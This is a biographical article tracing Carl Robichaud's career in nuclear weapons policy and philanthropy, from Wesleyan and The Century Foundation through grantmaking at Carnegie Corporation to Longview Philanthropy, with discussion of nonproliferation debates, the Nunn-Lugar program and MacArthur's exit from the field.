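# Carl Robichaud's career in nuclear policy and philanthropy

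## Education and first policy jobs, to 2008

Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons policy program at Longview Philanthropy, an organization that advises large donors. According to Longview's staff page, *Carl Robichaud*, he also co-manages its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which pools donations for nuclear grants. Before that, he led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large private foundation, for more than a decade.

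In both places he has worked as a program officer, who finds, assesses and recommends a foundation's grants in one field. Donors rely on program officers because they cannot easily pick nuclear projects from a distance. In a 2022 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, Robichaud explained that somebody has to know who the players are. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a grant did any good. In a 2023 oral history, the Wilson Center's *Interview with Carl Robichaud*, he attributed this to the indirect way nuclear grants affect policy.

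Much of the field works on nonproliferation, meaning efforts, such as inspections of Iran's nuclear plants, to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to terrorists. Arms control refers to agreements that limit the number, type or use of weapons that states already have, such as a treaty that caps American and Russian missiles.

Both rest on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker fear the response. Robichaud told Hear This Idea that deterrence is a matter of psychology, because a government that relies on it has to keep its adversary afraid and so deliberately puts leaders under stress. He thinks the system is prone to failure, although no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

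Private money can also fund unofficial talks between rival countries. Ordinary diplomacy between governments is called track 1. In track 2 dialogue, unofficial experts from rival countries talk to each other, and in track 1.5 dialogue, officials join them. Robichaud believes that such talks helped to work out what a nuclear deal with Iran might contain. He concedes that it is hard to attribute success to them, partly because the participants keep the talks secret.

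### Wesleyan and Jonathan Schell

Robichaud traces his interest in nuclear policy to Wesleyan University in Connecticut, where he studied under Jonathan Schell and earned his bachelor's degree in 1999. Schell had written for *The New Yorker* and was later the peace and disarmament correspondent of *The Nation*, according to that magazine's tribute, *When Jonathan Schell Introduced Me to Robert McNamara*.

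In his best-known book, *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war might damage the natural world, above all the ozone layer, enough to end the human species. He granted that this was uncertain, but because extinction would be irreversible, he thought people had no right to gamble and should act as if the danger were established. He also held that extinction is a different kind of loss from the deaths of everyone alive, because it prevents all future generations from existing. He considered deterrence incoherent because it makes human survival depend on a threat to do what could end it. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and create a political order in which states no longer settle their disputes by war.

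The Cold War was over when Robichaud came across these ideas. He told Hear This Idea that he had assumed nuclear weapons were no longer a big deal and that the problem was probably insoluble anyway. Learning about the "doomsday machine" that governments had built and were still running was a wake-up call. Few people around him were thinking about it, so it seemed to him a neglected problem and a chance for a consequential career. He wrote his thesis on nuclear policy.

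He gave this account more than twenty years later, soon after joining Longview, where neglect is a common reason for choosing a cause. The thesis dates from the time, but he may have developed some of the reasoning after he became interested in the subject.

He accepted only part of Schell's position. In the interview he said that Schell got some of the science wrong, understandably given what people knew then, and that a nuclear war would probably not threaten all of humanity. He thinks the risk of such a war is low because governments, civil society and international law have managed the weapons fairly well. He kept the principle that some technologies threaten "the human story" as well as the people living through it. The podcast's host suggested that the same book probably inspired *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 work on threats to humanity's future. If so, Robichaud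 found in a 1980s disarmament writer's work a concern that longtermists, who see protecting the long-term future as a key moral priority, took up a generation later.

### From Wesleyan to Princeton

Before working in nuclear policy, Robichaud studied the Armenian diaspora on a Thomas J. Watson fellowship. The award pays graduating seniors to spend a year on an independent project outside the United States, in places where they have not lived before and without enrolling at a foreign university, according to Reed College's *Thomas J. Watson Fellowship*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' contributor biography, *Carl Robichaud*, lists him as a 1999 fellow, but Robichaud himself has given the years 2000–2001. Since the award goes to graduating seniors, 1999 is the more likely year for it, and he may have travelled later.

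By 2001 he was a program officer at the Global Security Institute, a disarmament group that the former US senator Alan Cranston had founded in 1999. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he coordinated programs on arms control and disarmament. He did not make grants, as program officers at foundations do. It was a bad time for arms control. The attacks of September 11 turned Washington's attention to terrorism, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defenses since 1972.

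Robichaud returned to university and earned a master's degree in public policy and international affairs from Princeton in 2004. In 2003, while a student, he held a Harold W. Rosenthal fellowship, which supports summer work in international affairs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the fellowship was connected with the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, and the Council on Foreign Relations. His list of publications includes a co-written 2004 study, *Rule of Law: The Missing Priority*, about organized crime in countries coming out of war. One of its cases was Afghanistan, which also took up a good part of his next job.

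### The Century Foundation and Afghanistan Watch

Robichaud was also a program officer at The Century Foundation, a think tank in New York, where his work was again research and writing. He covered nonproliferation and counterterrorism and directed a project called Afghanistan Watch, according to Brookings' *Carl Robichaud*, a guest author's biography from those years.

Two articles in *Mother Jones* from early 2006 give a fair idea of the foundation's case on Afghanistan. Both were published under the foundation's name with no individual author, so they show the institution's position but not necessarily Robichaud's own words. The first, *Afghan Realities* (2006), followed a London conference between Afghanistan and its donors. The foundation attributed the country's troubles to a single cause, a government too weak and too centralized to keep order, collect taxes or provide services in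 the provinces, which left a gap that the Taliban, local strongmen and drug traffickers were filling.

The foundation blamed the donors' priorities for much of this. It cited a RAND study that put aid per person in the early years of rebuilding at $679 in Bosnia, $526 in Kosovo, $233 in East Timor and $57 in Afghanistan. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the United States had allocated $66.5 billion to its Defense Department for Afghanistan since 2001. Reconstruction, humanitarian and economic aid, and the training of Afghan forces had together received $5.7 billion. About three-quarters of aid went through outside contractors and charities, so it tended to bypass the government it was supposed to strengthen. The plan for an army of 70,000 and a police force of 62,000 depended on tax revenue that the state did not have, and the foundation pointed out that these forces would provide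 security only as long as they were paid.

A month later, Bush visited Kabul for less than five hours. In *Another Pitstop Kabul* (Mother Jones, 2006), the foundation argued that Bush's decision not to stay the night or announce the trip revealed as much about security as the Pentagon's counts of troops trained and insurgents killed. It complained that the Iraq war had drawn away special forces and the administration's most capable diplomat on Afghanistan, Zalmay Khalilzad.

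The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Measuring aid per person makes aid to small countries look more generous, and Afghanistan had many times Bosnia's population. The military total also included spending on American forces, so officials could not simply have redirected it to schools and courts. A government too weak to collect taxes might also have struggled to spend a sudden, large increase in aid honestly. Still, the warning about an army without a state to support it has held up well. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul as the Afghan army collapsed.

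Robichaud wrote "Made in Iran", which Afghanistan Watch published on April 19, 2007, a day after *The New York Times* reported American statements that Iranian arms had been captured in Afghanistan. Iran was also the hardest case in the nuclear book he was editing at the time. War Report's *Afghan Archives*, a reading list on the insurgency, includes the piece.

### *Breaking the Nuclear Impasse*

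That book, *Breaking the Nuclear Impasse* (2007), is the main work of these years. Robichaud edited it with Jeffrey Laurenti, a senior fellow at the foundation who had long worked on United Nations policy. Nuclear diplomacy was then at an impasse. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on anything of substance at their five-yearly review in 2005. North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and Iran was enriching uranium over the Security Council's objections.

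The editors gathered contributors who disagreed about the remedy. The bookseller Fishpond's list of contents includes a chapter by Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, and "Nuclear Pessimism Is Not the Answer" by Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center. Christopher Chyba, a scientist at Princeton, discussed nuclear and biological weapons together. William Potter, who ran a nonproliferation research center in California, wrote about the principles of the field. An appendix contained a debate on keeping Iran free of nuclear weapons.

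Hans Blix and Henry Sokolski represent the two ends of the range of views. Blix, a Swedish diplomat, had headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants for the treaty, and then led the UN weapons inspections in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. His chapter is called "Restoring Faith in the Double Bargain". Diplomats usually describe the treaty's bargain as a promise by states without nuclear weapons never to get them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate their own disarmament. An international commission that Blix chaired had argued in 2006 that as long as any state has nuclear weapons, others will want them. On this view, the nuclear powers had undermined the treaty by neglecting their side of the bargain, and could hardly expect others to accept new restrictions while they kept their arsenals.

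Sokolski, who directs a nonproliferation think tank in Washington, thought the problem was the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In his chapter *Market-Fortified Nonproliferation* (2007), he objected that Washington and Tehran read this in much the same way, as allowing a state to do anything short of building a bomb if it declares the work and admits inspectors. On that reading, Iran's uranium enrichment was legal, and its offense was failing to declare it in time.

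Sokolski considered this reading dangerous because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can switch to making a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a matter of days. Plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel pose a similar problem, and their bookkeeping is poor. In 2003 Japanese officials admitted that they could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at the Tokai-mura plant, enough for more than forty crude bombs, even though international inspectors were watching it. The operators thought that over half had probably gone into the plant's waste. The case is evidence of loose measurement, not theft, but loose measurement worried Sokolski because inspectors who visit such a plant cannot count on noticing a diversion early enough for anyone to stop it.

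He also thought the treaty's history supported his view. In the late 1960s Spain, Romania, Brazil and Mexico each proposed adding a right to the whole fuel cycle, including fuel-making, and each proposal failed. Articles I and II forbid states to give or seek help in making nuclear weapons, and Sokolski took that to cover technology that brings a country close to having a bomb. This argument is weaker than the technical one. The negotiators did not prohibit fuel-making by declining to spell out a right to it, and the State Department's own lawyers read the treaty the opposite way.

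Sokolski expected governments to be slow to change their minds, because the United States had condoned fuel-making by Japan, Germany, Brazil and other friends. In the meantime, he proposed to work through prices. He argued that the most dangerous nuclear projects were also the least economic: reactors in countries rich in oil and gas, or fuel plants in countries with few reactors to supply. Governments sustained them by subsidizing finance and insurance. He wanted open bidding for power projects at full cost, a carbon tax, an end to subsidies for every fuel, and trade penalties for states that kept subsidizing. He opposed the popular alternative of guaranteeing cheap reactor fuel to countries that gave up making their own, because fuel was already easy to buy and the offer conceded that countries had a right to make it, which he disputed.

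He admitted that none of this would solve the problem of Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programs, but it might keep other countries from following their example, such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which were then planning their first large nuclear power stations.

The two men disagreed about what sustains the treaty. If states comply because they think the terms are fair, then a stricter reading of Article IV, imposed by countries that keep their own bombs, could lose more cooperation than it gains. If a country with a fuel plant needs only days to build a weapon, American or Russian disarmament will not lengthen that time. Governments never clearly chose between these views. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran continue enriching uranium, but only to a low level and under close inspection, which falls well short of what Sokolski wanted.

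Robichaud co-wrote the book's second chapter, "Into the Breach: The Drive for a New Global Nuclear Strategy", with Joseph Cirincione, a Washington arms control analyst who soon afterwards became president of the Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker in the same field. He wrote the ninth and last chapter, "Reversing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons", alone. Reversal had recent precedents, since South Africa had dismantled a small arsenal around 1990 and Libya had given up its weapons program in 2003. In 2022 Robichaud was still arguing that proliferation is not inevitable. He told Hear This Idea that the bomb had reached only nine countries in 77 years, and asked his host to name another technology of that age that had not spread everywhere.

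At The Century Foundation, Robichaud worked on nonproliferation and counterterrorism, the field's main concerns after September 11. His emphasis later changed, and by 2022 he thought the field had focused too much on Iran, North Korea and the fear of nuclear terrorism, and too little on the American and Russian arsenals, which hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. He had spent most of the years in between at Carnegie Corporation, which he joined in 2008. As a program officer there, he made funding recommendations for the first time.

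## Nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2008 to 2021

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set up Carnegie Corporation of New York in 1911 to give money away, chiefly for education and international peace. People often confuse it with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank he had founded a year earlier. The Corporation funds work by other organizations, including the Endowment, which employs its own researchers.

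The Corporation had funded nuclear work since the early 1980s, when it started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. Robichaud joined its International Peace and Security program. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he handled grants for training the next generation of experts and for nuclear governance, meaning the treaties, agencies and rules that restrain nuclear programs. He also helped shape the foundation's nuclear strategy, according to the Wilson Center.

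### What Carnegie paid for

In October 2014 an analyst from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was looking into nuclear weapons policy, interviewed Robichaud about the field. The interviewer's notes, *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), paraphrase his estimates that Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation each gave about $10 million a year to nuclear work and that the Ploughshares Fund gave $4–5 million. In his 2020 talk *Facing the risk of nuclear war in the 21st century*, he put worldwide philanthropic spending on nuclear weapons issues at less than $50 million a year. Carnegie's trustees made the final decisions on grants, but in a field that small, its program officer's recommendations mattered a good deal.

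The money went to policy research, track 2 talks on Iran and North Korea, and training. Some projects were modest. China, Japan and South Korea each had a nuclear security training center, but until recently the three centers had not communicated with one another, so Carnegie paid for workshops to bring them together. It also supported work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, on how the United States and Russia could take missiles off high alert.

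Robichaud thought funders neglected the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency had about $150 million a year for inspections and related checks, far too little to monitor all nuclear activity. Under its standard agreements, it mostly checks the materials and sites that a government declares. A stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared material, but many states had not accepted it. Carnegie held a workshop to introduce the inspectors to people who know about satellite imagery or data analysis.

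Carnegie's charter made it difficult to fund research abroad. Robichaud thought that foreign projects might yield larger returns, but he advised new funders not to start with them. Countries such as India, China and Russia had little tradition of independent policy research, and people in those with a colonial past tended to resent outside money in security matters. The charter did allow some foreign funding. According to Carnegie, foreign institutions could apply to a competition it opened in 2014 if they showed that their research was relevant to Americans.

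### The Nunn-Lugar example

Robichaud's favorite evidence that private money can change nuclear policy is the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The program grew out of arms control discussions between American and Soviet scientists. Foundations started paying for these meetings in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more contact with the West. Robichaud told Hear This Idea that the heads of Soviet laboratories would not have opened their doors to the State Department or the CIA, but would talk to other scientists, who shared their technical problems and some of their bureaucratic ones.

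As the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet scientists told their American contacts that there was no money left to control nuclear material. Guards and weapons scientists were going unpaid, and the scientists might go to work for the highest bidder. By Robichaud's account, the US government had not yet recognized the danger. The American scientists raised the alarm, and Carnegie, MacArthur and the Ford Foundation paid for research and pilot projects to show what could be done.

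Nunn and Lugar then took the idea to Congress, which in late 1991 allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on it. The program paid to replace gates, install modern systems for guarding and counting nuclear material, and keep scientists employed so that they would not look for work in North Korea, Iraq or Iran. It also covered chemical and biological weapons.

Robichaud said in 2022 that very few of the scientists are known to have gone to work elsewhere, and that nobody knows of any significant amount of material going missing, although there were some minor thefts. He considers the program one of the best security investments the United States has made, dollar for dollar. According to Open Philanthropy, he thought in 2014 that without the foundations the program would have come much later, if at all. In 2020 he said it probably never would have happened.

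The 2014 version is easier to believe. The Soviet collapse was front-page news, and somebody in Washington would have started to worry about the weapons eventually. But the early 1990s were the dangerous years, so even a short delay could have done serious harm. The foundations' share of the credit for the results is harder to judge, because Congress paid for most of the work and the Russian government had to allow it. Robichaud was also describing his own employer's achievement, and Nunn sat on its board at some point. The program also depended on Russia wanting American help, and in 2013 Russia let the original agreement lapse.

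His other examples from 2014 were the 1980s protests against the arms race, New START and the theory of deterrence. New START is the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. He thought that groups with foundation money had helped win support for it from both parties and from respected defense figures. The theory of deterrence came largely from universities and think tanks between the 1950s and the 1970s. He counted it as an example of influence because outsiders had worked out ideas that governments used for decades, though it is an odd success for him to claim, given how prone to failure he thinks deterrence is.

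### Advocacy and its limits

Robichaud told Open Philanthropy that the field had plenty of research capacity but was weak at advocacy, meaning campaigns to persuade the public and lawmakers. Carnegie did not fund direct political advocacy, and neither did MacArthur or the Stanton Foundation, which paid for fellowships and academic posts. This was partly because American law bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying. Ploughshares, a public charity with more freedom, paid for campaigns on Iran and on the nuclear weapons budget.

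Robichaud thought campaigns worked best with a clear goal that people could reach soon. If negotiators struck a deal with Iran, for example, advocates could defend it in Congress. They could also question whether Washington should buy new nuclear submarines and bombers, a decision that was getting hardly any public attention. Campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons had struggled because the goal seemed abstract and far off.

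There is a good case for Carnegie's restraint. Officials of both parties are more likely to trust research from a funder that does not campaign, and taking sides can discredit a funder's grantees. In 2016 the Associated Press reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio $100,000 in 2015, partly for coverage of Iran's nuclear program, and opponents of the Iran deal seized on the report. The case for advocacy is that good research won't change policy unless people in power feel pressure to read it.

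In July 2017, Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation jointly announced 11 grants worth $4.4 million for work on the dangers of nuclear materials (Ford 2017, *Eleven Grants to Support Nuclear Security*). According to MacArthur, one of the grants paid for outreach to members of Congress to rebuild bipartisan leadership on the subject.

Robichaud did not think more advocacy in the United States would solve the biggest problems. President Barack Obama wanted to reduce the number of American nuclear weapons and their alert level, but Robichaud considered this infeasible unless Russia did the same. President Vladimir Putin was firmly opposed, and even the best American campaign would not change his mind. Advocacy was also difficult in South Asia, where Robichaud saw the greatest risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan kept security matters secret and had little tolerance for private groups that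 questioned national policy, so any campaign there would have to involve serving officials.

### N Square and a podcast

If the public had lost interest in nuclear weapons, one possible response was to bring in people from outside the field. Carnegie, MacArthur, Ploughshares, the Hewlett Foundation and the Skoll Global Threats Fund created N Square to do this. It began as a two-year, $2.4 million pilot, according to *A conversation with Erika Gregory on September 22, 2014* (2014), Open Philanthropy's interview with N Square's founding director. The arrangement let the foundations try unusual ideas at arm's length.

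When N Square launched publicly in May 2015, Robichaud explained the plan in Carnegie Corporation's *New Ideas for a Nuke-Free World* (2015). N Square would introduce nuclear experts to people who understood fields such as crowdsourcing or big data, and would look for new tools. He wondered whether virtual reality could train inspectors who might get to go through a nuclear site only once, and whether machine learning could reveal patterns in the spread of weapons technology. He said the funders were not afraid of failure.

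N Square spent its first two years mainly making small grants to speculative projects. Its staff found this unsatisfying because one-off grants did not change how the field worked, so they turned to fellowships that put nuclear specialists in teams with designers, filmmakers and technologists. By March 2023, 122 people had been fellows, according to *After Eight* (2023), N Square's review of its own record. The first three groups of fellows produced nearly two dozen prototypes. One was Datayo, a platform for tracking security threats with public data, which started with $50,000 from Carnegie and Skoll and later moved to the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna. Another was a YouTube series in which nuclear experts told stories while getting drunk, which drew nearly 40,000 views. Carnegie also funded further work on about a dozen of the most promising projects.

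These are mostly counts of people and products. N Square's survey of its own participants was favorable, but only 49 people answered it, and people who liked the program were probably more likely to reply. In the review, participants complained that support disappeared when a fellowship ended, and N Square admitted that it had fallen somewhat short of changing the field's structures. One of its funders wanted more analysis of what had worked and why. N Square never expected to have a direct, traceable effect on proliferation or disarmament. It did give some people new colleagues and new methods, which is a reasonable result for a small pilot, but no one knows whether it made nuclear war less likely.

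Carnegie and MacArthur also supported *A Most Terrible Weapon*, a podcast from the defense and foreign policy website War on the Rocks. The host, Usha Sahay, told the story of the early Cold War through the choices that American and Soviet leaders faced, and interviewed historians and other experts. Six episodes came out between October and December 2020. The podcast fitted Carnegie's rules because it educated the public without asking listeners to support any policy. Robichaud was still recommending it two years later.

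### New weapons and old deterrence

Robichaud's most sustained project at Carnegie was research on how new technology affects deterrence. For example, a country with good missile defenses might think it could strike first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that remained. The enemy knows this, which gives it a reason to fire early in a crisis. Cyberweapons and very fast, accurate conventional missiles can create similar fears. Governments usually study these problems from their own points of view, and Robichaud thought that independent researchers could study the whole problem.

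In late 2014 Carnegie issued a call for proposals. Each grant could run for two years and pay up to $500,000. Carnegie wanted work on dangers that might arise within five to fifteen years, and asked applicants to involve policymakers from the start. It gave extra weight to teams that combined technical and political expertise, or people of different political views. It also welcomed researchers who thought that others had exaggerated the threat.

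Nearly 50 teams applied. In October 2015 Carnegie chose six, for a total of $3 million, according to Ford (2015), in *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants*:

| Winner | Subject |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | How non-nuclear technology could make nuclear use more likely |
| Center for a New American Security, with Harvard University | Disruptive technology and stability between the United States and Russia |
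| Georgetown University | Disruptive technology, strategic vulnerability and the future of deterrence |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | How cyber conflicts escalate, studied through scenarios |
| King's College London | The effect of missile defense on deterrence |
| RAND Corporation | How to slow the spread of hypersonic missiles |

Robichaud wanted the teams to use unclassified sources so that anyone, including experts in other countries, could check and dispute the results. Carnegie also deliberately supported mid-career scholars, whom most grant programs overlooked in favor of senior figures and students, according to its *New Technologies and the Nuclear Threat* (2015).

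At least two of the projects led to substantial publications. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in the journal *International Security* in 2018 about "entanglement", the use of some satellites and radars for both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. RAND proposed in a 2017 study that the United States, Russia and China agree not to export complete hypersonic missiles or their main components. The three governments were competing to build these weapons, and had made no such agreement by the time Robichaud left Carnegie Corporation.

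Carnegie issued a second call for research on the subject in December 2016, warning that the world was on the cusp of a new arms race, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Carnegie Corporation Seeking Research on Emerging Technology Threats to Nuclear Stability* (2016). A 2017 grant funded a project that questioned the usual theory. Its premise was that new technology might be dangerous when it helps a rising power catch up with an established one, even if it gives no one a reason to strike first, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database*.

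In December 2019 Carnegie made eight more grants, worth just over $3 million, chosen from 50 proposals. *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security* (Ford, 2019) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received $400,000 to study how machine learning might lead to a new kind of arms race. The Australian National University received $450,000 to examine whether better sensors and AI could make submarines easier to find. This would matter because several nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to strike back after an attack.

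The program continued after Robichaud left. In October 2025 seven organizations won $3.2 million for research on AI, cyberspace, outer space and quantum technology, according to Carnegie Corporation (2025). The foundation has funded three rounds of similar size over ten years, which suggests that it found the work useful but is not evidence that the work made anyone safer.

The nearest thing to an outside assessment is *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco 2025), which Carnegie funded. Michal Onderco, a political scientist in Rotterdam, and a colleague interviewed more than 40 people, including Robichaud. Asked whether private groups had directly reduced the risk of nuclear use, Onderco answered "not really," though he said they had done better at building networks and bringing new ideas and people into the debate. Funders told the researchers they were frustrated at how little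 they had shifted policy. The study relies on interviews and covers many kinds of groups, so it cannot show the effect of any particular Carnegie grant. Still, given Carnegie's funding, the researchers had little reason to be too harsh.

### "We still live with the risk"

In March 2020 Robichaud gave a video talk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British organization that promotes using evidence to do the most good. He argued that cyberattacks and AI had probably raised the risk of nuclear war and that close calls are inherent to deterrence, according to Carnegie Corporation's *We Still Live with the Risk of Nuclear War* (2020).

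His main example was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American intelligence correctly reported that the Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba were not yet ready to fire, but it missed the 158 nuclear warheads already on the island, some meant for use against an invasion force. Most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes or an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which was also dangerous. When an American destroyer dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, the submarine's captain thought war might have begun and ordered the use of a nuclear torpedo. By Robichaud's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to agree. Crew members' memories differ on how close the captain came to firing.

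Robichaud did not think that better equipment or calmer leaders would end such episodes, because deterrence works partly by putting leaders under stress, and they have to decide quickly with poor information. New technology makes their position worse. In a crisis, a leader now has to assume that hackers may have compromised part of nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures used to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. States with small arsenals, such as North Korea, fear that accurate conventional missiles could disarm them. He also worried that a government might let an AI system launch weapons to make its threat to use them credible. He called this terrifying, because AI systems are unreliable and open to attack.

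Robichaud said that complex systems of this kind are destined to fail, given enough time. This is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. With a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over 75 years is about 53 percent. But the yearly risk can fall, and he had proposals for lowering it. In 2022 he told Hear This Idea that AI could also help by making early warning more reliable, if governments did this well. Supporters of deterrence would add that fear of nuclear war has kept the great powers from fighting one another since 1945, so removing the danger might bring back wars between them. Robichaud acknowledged the argument that spending on nuclear weapons prevents nuclear war, but noted that critics find it circular, since without the weapons there would be no such war to prevent.

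He said that in the long run only eliminating nuclear weapons could reduce the risk to zero. In the meantime he favored a pledge by nuclear powers never to use the weapons first, a joint promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and an extension of New START, which the two presidents could agree to at once. He thought a few dozen people in key positions could make such changes, though he admitted he might be too optimistic. Obama had come to office with sensible plans, and the bureaucracy had frustrated most of them.

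In February 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. Biden had promised the extension during his campaign, and nobody can say how much the foundations' years of arms control work influenced it.

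## The move to Longview Philanthropy, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021, the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder in the field, announced that it would end its nuclear grantmaking in 2023. Three members of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, wrote in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that breaking the news to longtime partners was extraordinarily difficult. Robichaud was still running the second-largest program, at Carnegie Corporation. He left later that year for his own reasons, but MacArthur's exit helped create his next job.

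Robichaud told Hear This Idea that he gave up his "dream job" at Carnegie to spend a year traveling with his family. Longview Philanthropy dates his departure to August 2021, while a copy of his LinkedIn profile gives October. He began advising Longview part-time that year. Longview launched its nuclear program in December 2021, and he joined full-time in September 2022 to co-lead it.

### Advising donors

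Longview is a London organization that grew out of the effective altruism movement. According to EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, the organization worked in 2022 on institutions for future generations, research into which problems matter most, and existential risks, meaning disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Carnegie Corporation has an endowment, a permanent fund whose returns pay for its grants, so its program officers know they will have money to spend. Longview has none, and its donors decide whether to fund the projects it recommends. Robichaud now had to help persuade donors to fund work on nuclear war as well as choose the grants, but if they agreed with him, there was no fixed limit on what he could spend. An endowment is safer because donors can lose interest or lose their money. But a foundation's board can also change its mind, as MacArthur's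 had just done.

Longview, which is concerned with existential risk, hired Robichaud even though he did not expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. Part of the explanation is that a nuclear war could make other dangers worse. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, credited him with this point and added examples. Frightened governments might build surveillance states, rush to rely on AI systems they could not control, or turn to biological weapons once the taboo on nuclear use was gone.

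### How much money was leaving

Kit Harris of Longview announced the program in early 2022, in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. Harris wrote that MacArthur's exit had prompted Longview to consider nuclear security, because many capable people would soon need new funding and the upheaval made it a good time to steer the field toward the most important goals. Longview was already looking at grants in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

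Harris wrote that MacArthur provided roughly half of all philanthropic money for nuclear work and gave two estimates. According to the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of grants, MacArthur gave 54 percent of $51.9 million in 2018, or about $28 million. ORS Impact, a consulting firm that evaluated MacArthur's program, put the share at 45 percent of $81 million, or about $36 million.

MacArthur did not usually give that much in a year. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) reports $100.8 million in nuclear grants from October 2014 to June 2020, an average of less than $18 million a year. Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, put the average at about $15 million in a field of about $47 million, which is closer to a third than a half. Part of the difference may be due to how grants are recorded. Foundations often pay a grant over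 several years, and a database that counts the whole sum in the first year will show some unusually large years. The index also depends on what funders choose to report and leaves out anonymous donors.

The field was small by any of these figures. Robichaud told Hear This Idea that philanthropists spent about $50 million a year on nuclear weapons issues and about $10 billion on climate change. He called the climate figure 20 times as large, but it is 200 times as large. Toma compared the field's spending with the $63.4 billion a year that, by her figures, the US government spends on nuclear weapons.

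Robichaud thought more money would help, though the shortage alone did not prove it. He thought most donors stayed away because they believed either that nuclear weapons were a relic or that nobody outside government could do anything about them. Many board members had also never been decision-makers during a serious nuclear crisis.

### MacArthur's big bet

The MacArthur Foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades before it changed its approach in 2015, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. It then made nuclear security one of its "big bets", large programs with an ambitious goal and a time limit. The goal was to end production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur hoped for a stable system of nuclear treaties and rules by 2025 and a negotiated agreement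 on fissile material by 2030.

ORS Impact interviewed grantees and officials and found that the grants had had some effect. One of its clearest examples involved a plant in South Carolina that the US government was building to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. MacArthur's grantees had argued for years that the plant was risky and wasteful. By 2014 the projected cost of finishing it had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. Congress allowed the Energy Department to stop construction in 2017, and the project closed in 2018. Officials confirmed that outside experts had influenced the debate, though a project so far over budget might have been canceled anyway.

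Congress also started to fund research on submarine reactors that would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. It provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019.

A global agreement was no closer. Efforts to start talks on banning the production of fissile material had stalled, and the United States had left both the Iran deal and its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. ORS Impact concluded that grantees could use political openings but not reliably create them. It saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to either of MacArthur's goals.

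There is a good case for stopping at that point. A foundation that never says what result would make it quit can keep paying the same organizations out of habit, and goals with dates help a board notice that a plan is failing. The money also has other uses. MacArthur was not impatient, since it had been in the field for about four decades. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports its defense that it has to end programs to change with the times and support a wider range of grantees.

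### Harms avoided

Robichaud thought MacArthur had ended the program because it did not fit the board's framework, not because it was failing. Big bets make sense for some problems, he told Hear This Idea, but success in nuclear policy depends too much on things no foundation controls. A board can easily take credit when a grant starts something new or speeds up a good trend. But if the world is becoming more dangerous, a useful grant may only slow the decline, and the board has to imagine how much worse things would have been without its money. He wanted funders to commit without asking for proof of progress every year. He added that MacArthur had been the field's most generous funder and had generally handled its departure well.

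Michael Krepon, who had written a chapter for Robichaud's 2007 book, was blunter. He argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur had in effect bet every year on preventing nuclear war and had won every time. It then added the goal of ending fissile material production and left when the problem persisted. He pointed out that homelessness, which he said MacArthur would take up next, would persist too. Krepon acknowledged that MacArthur had helped fund his work.

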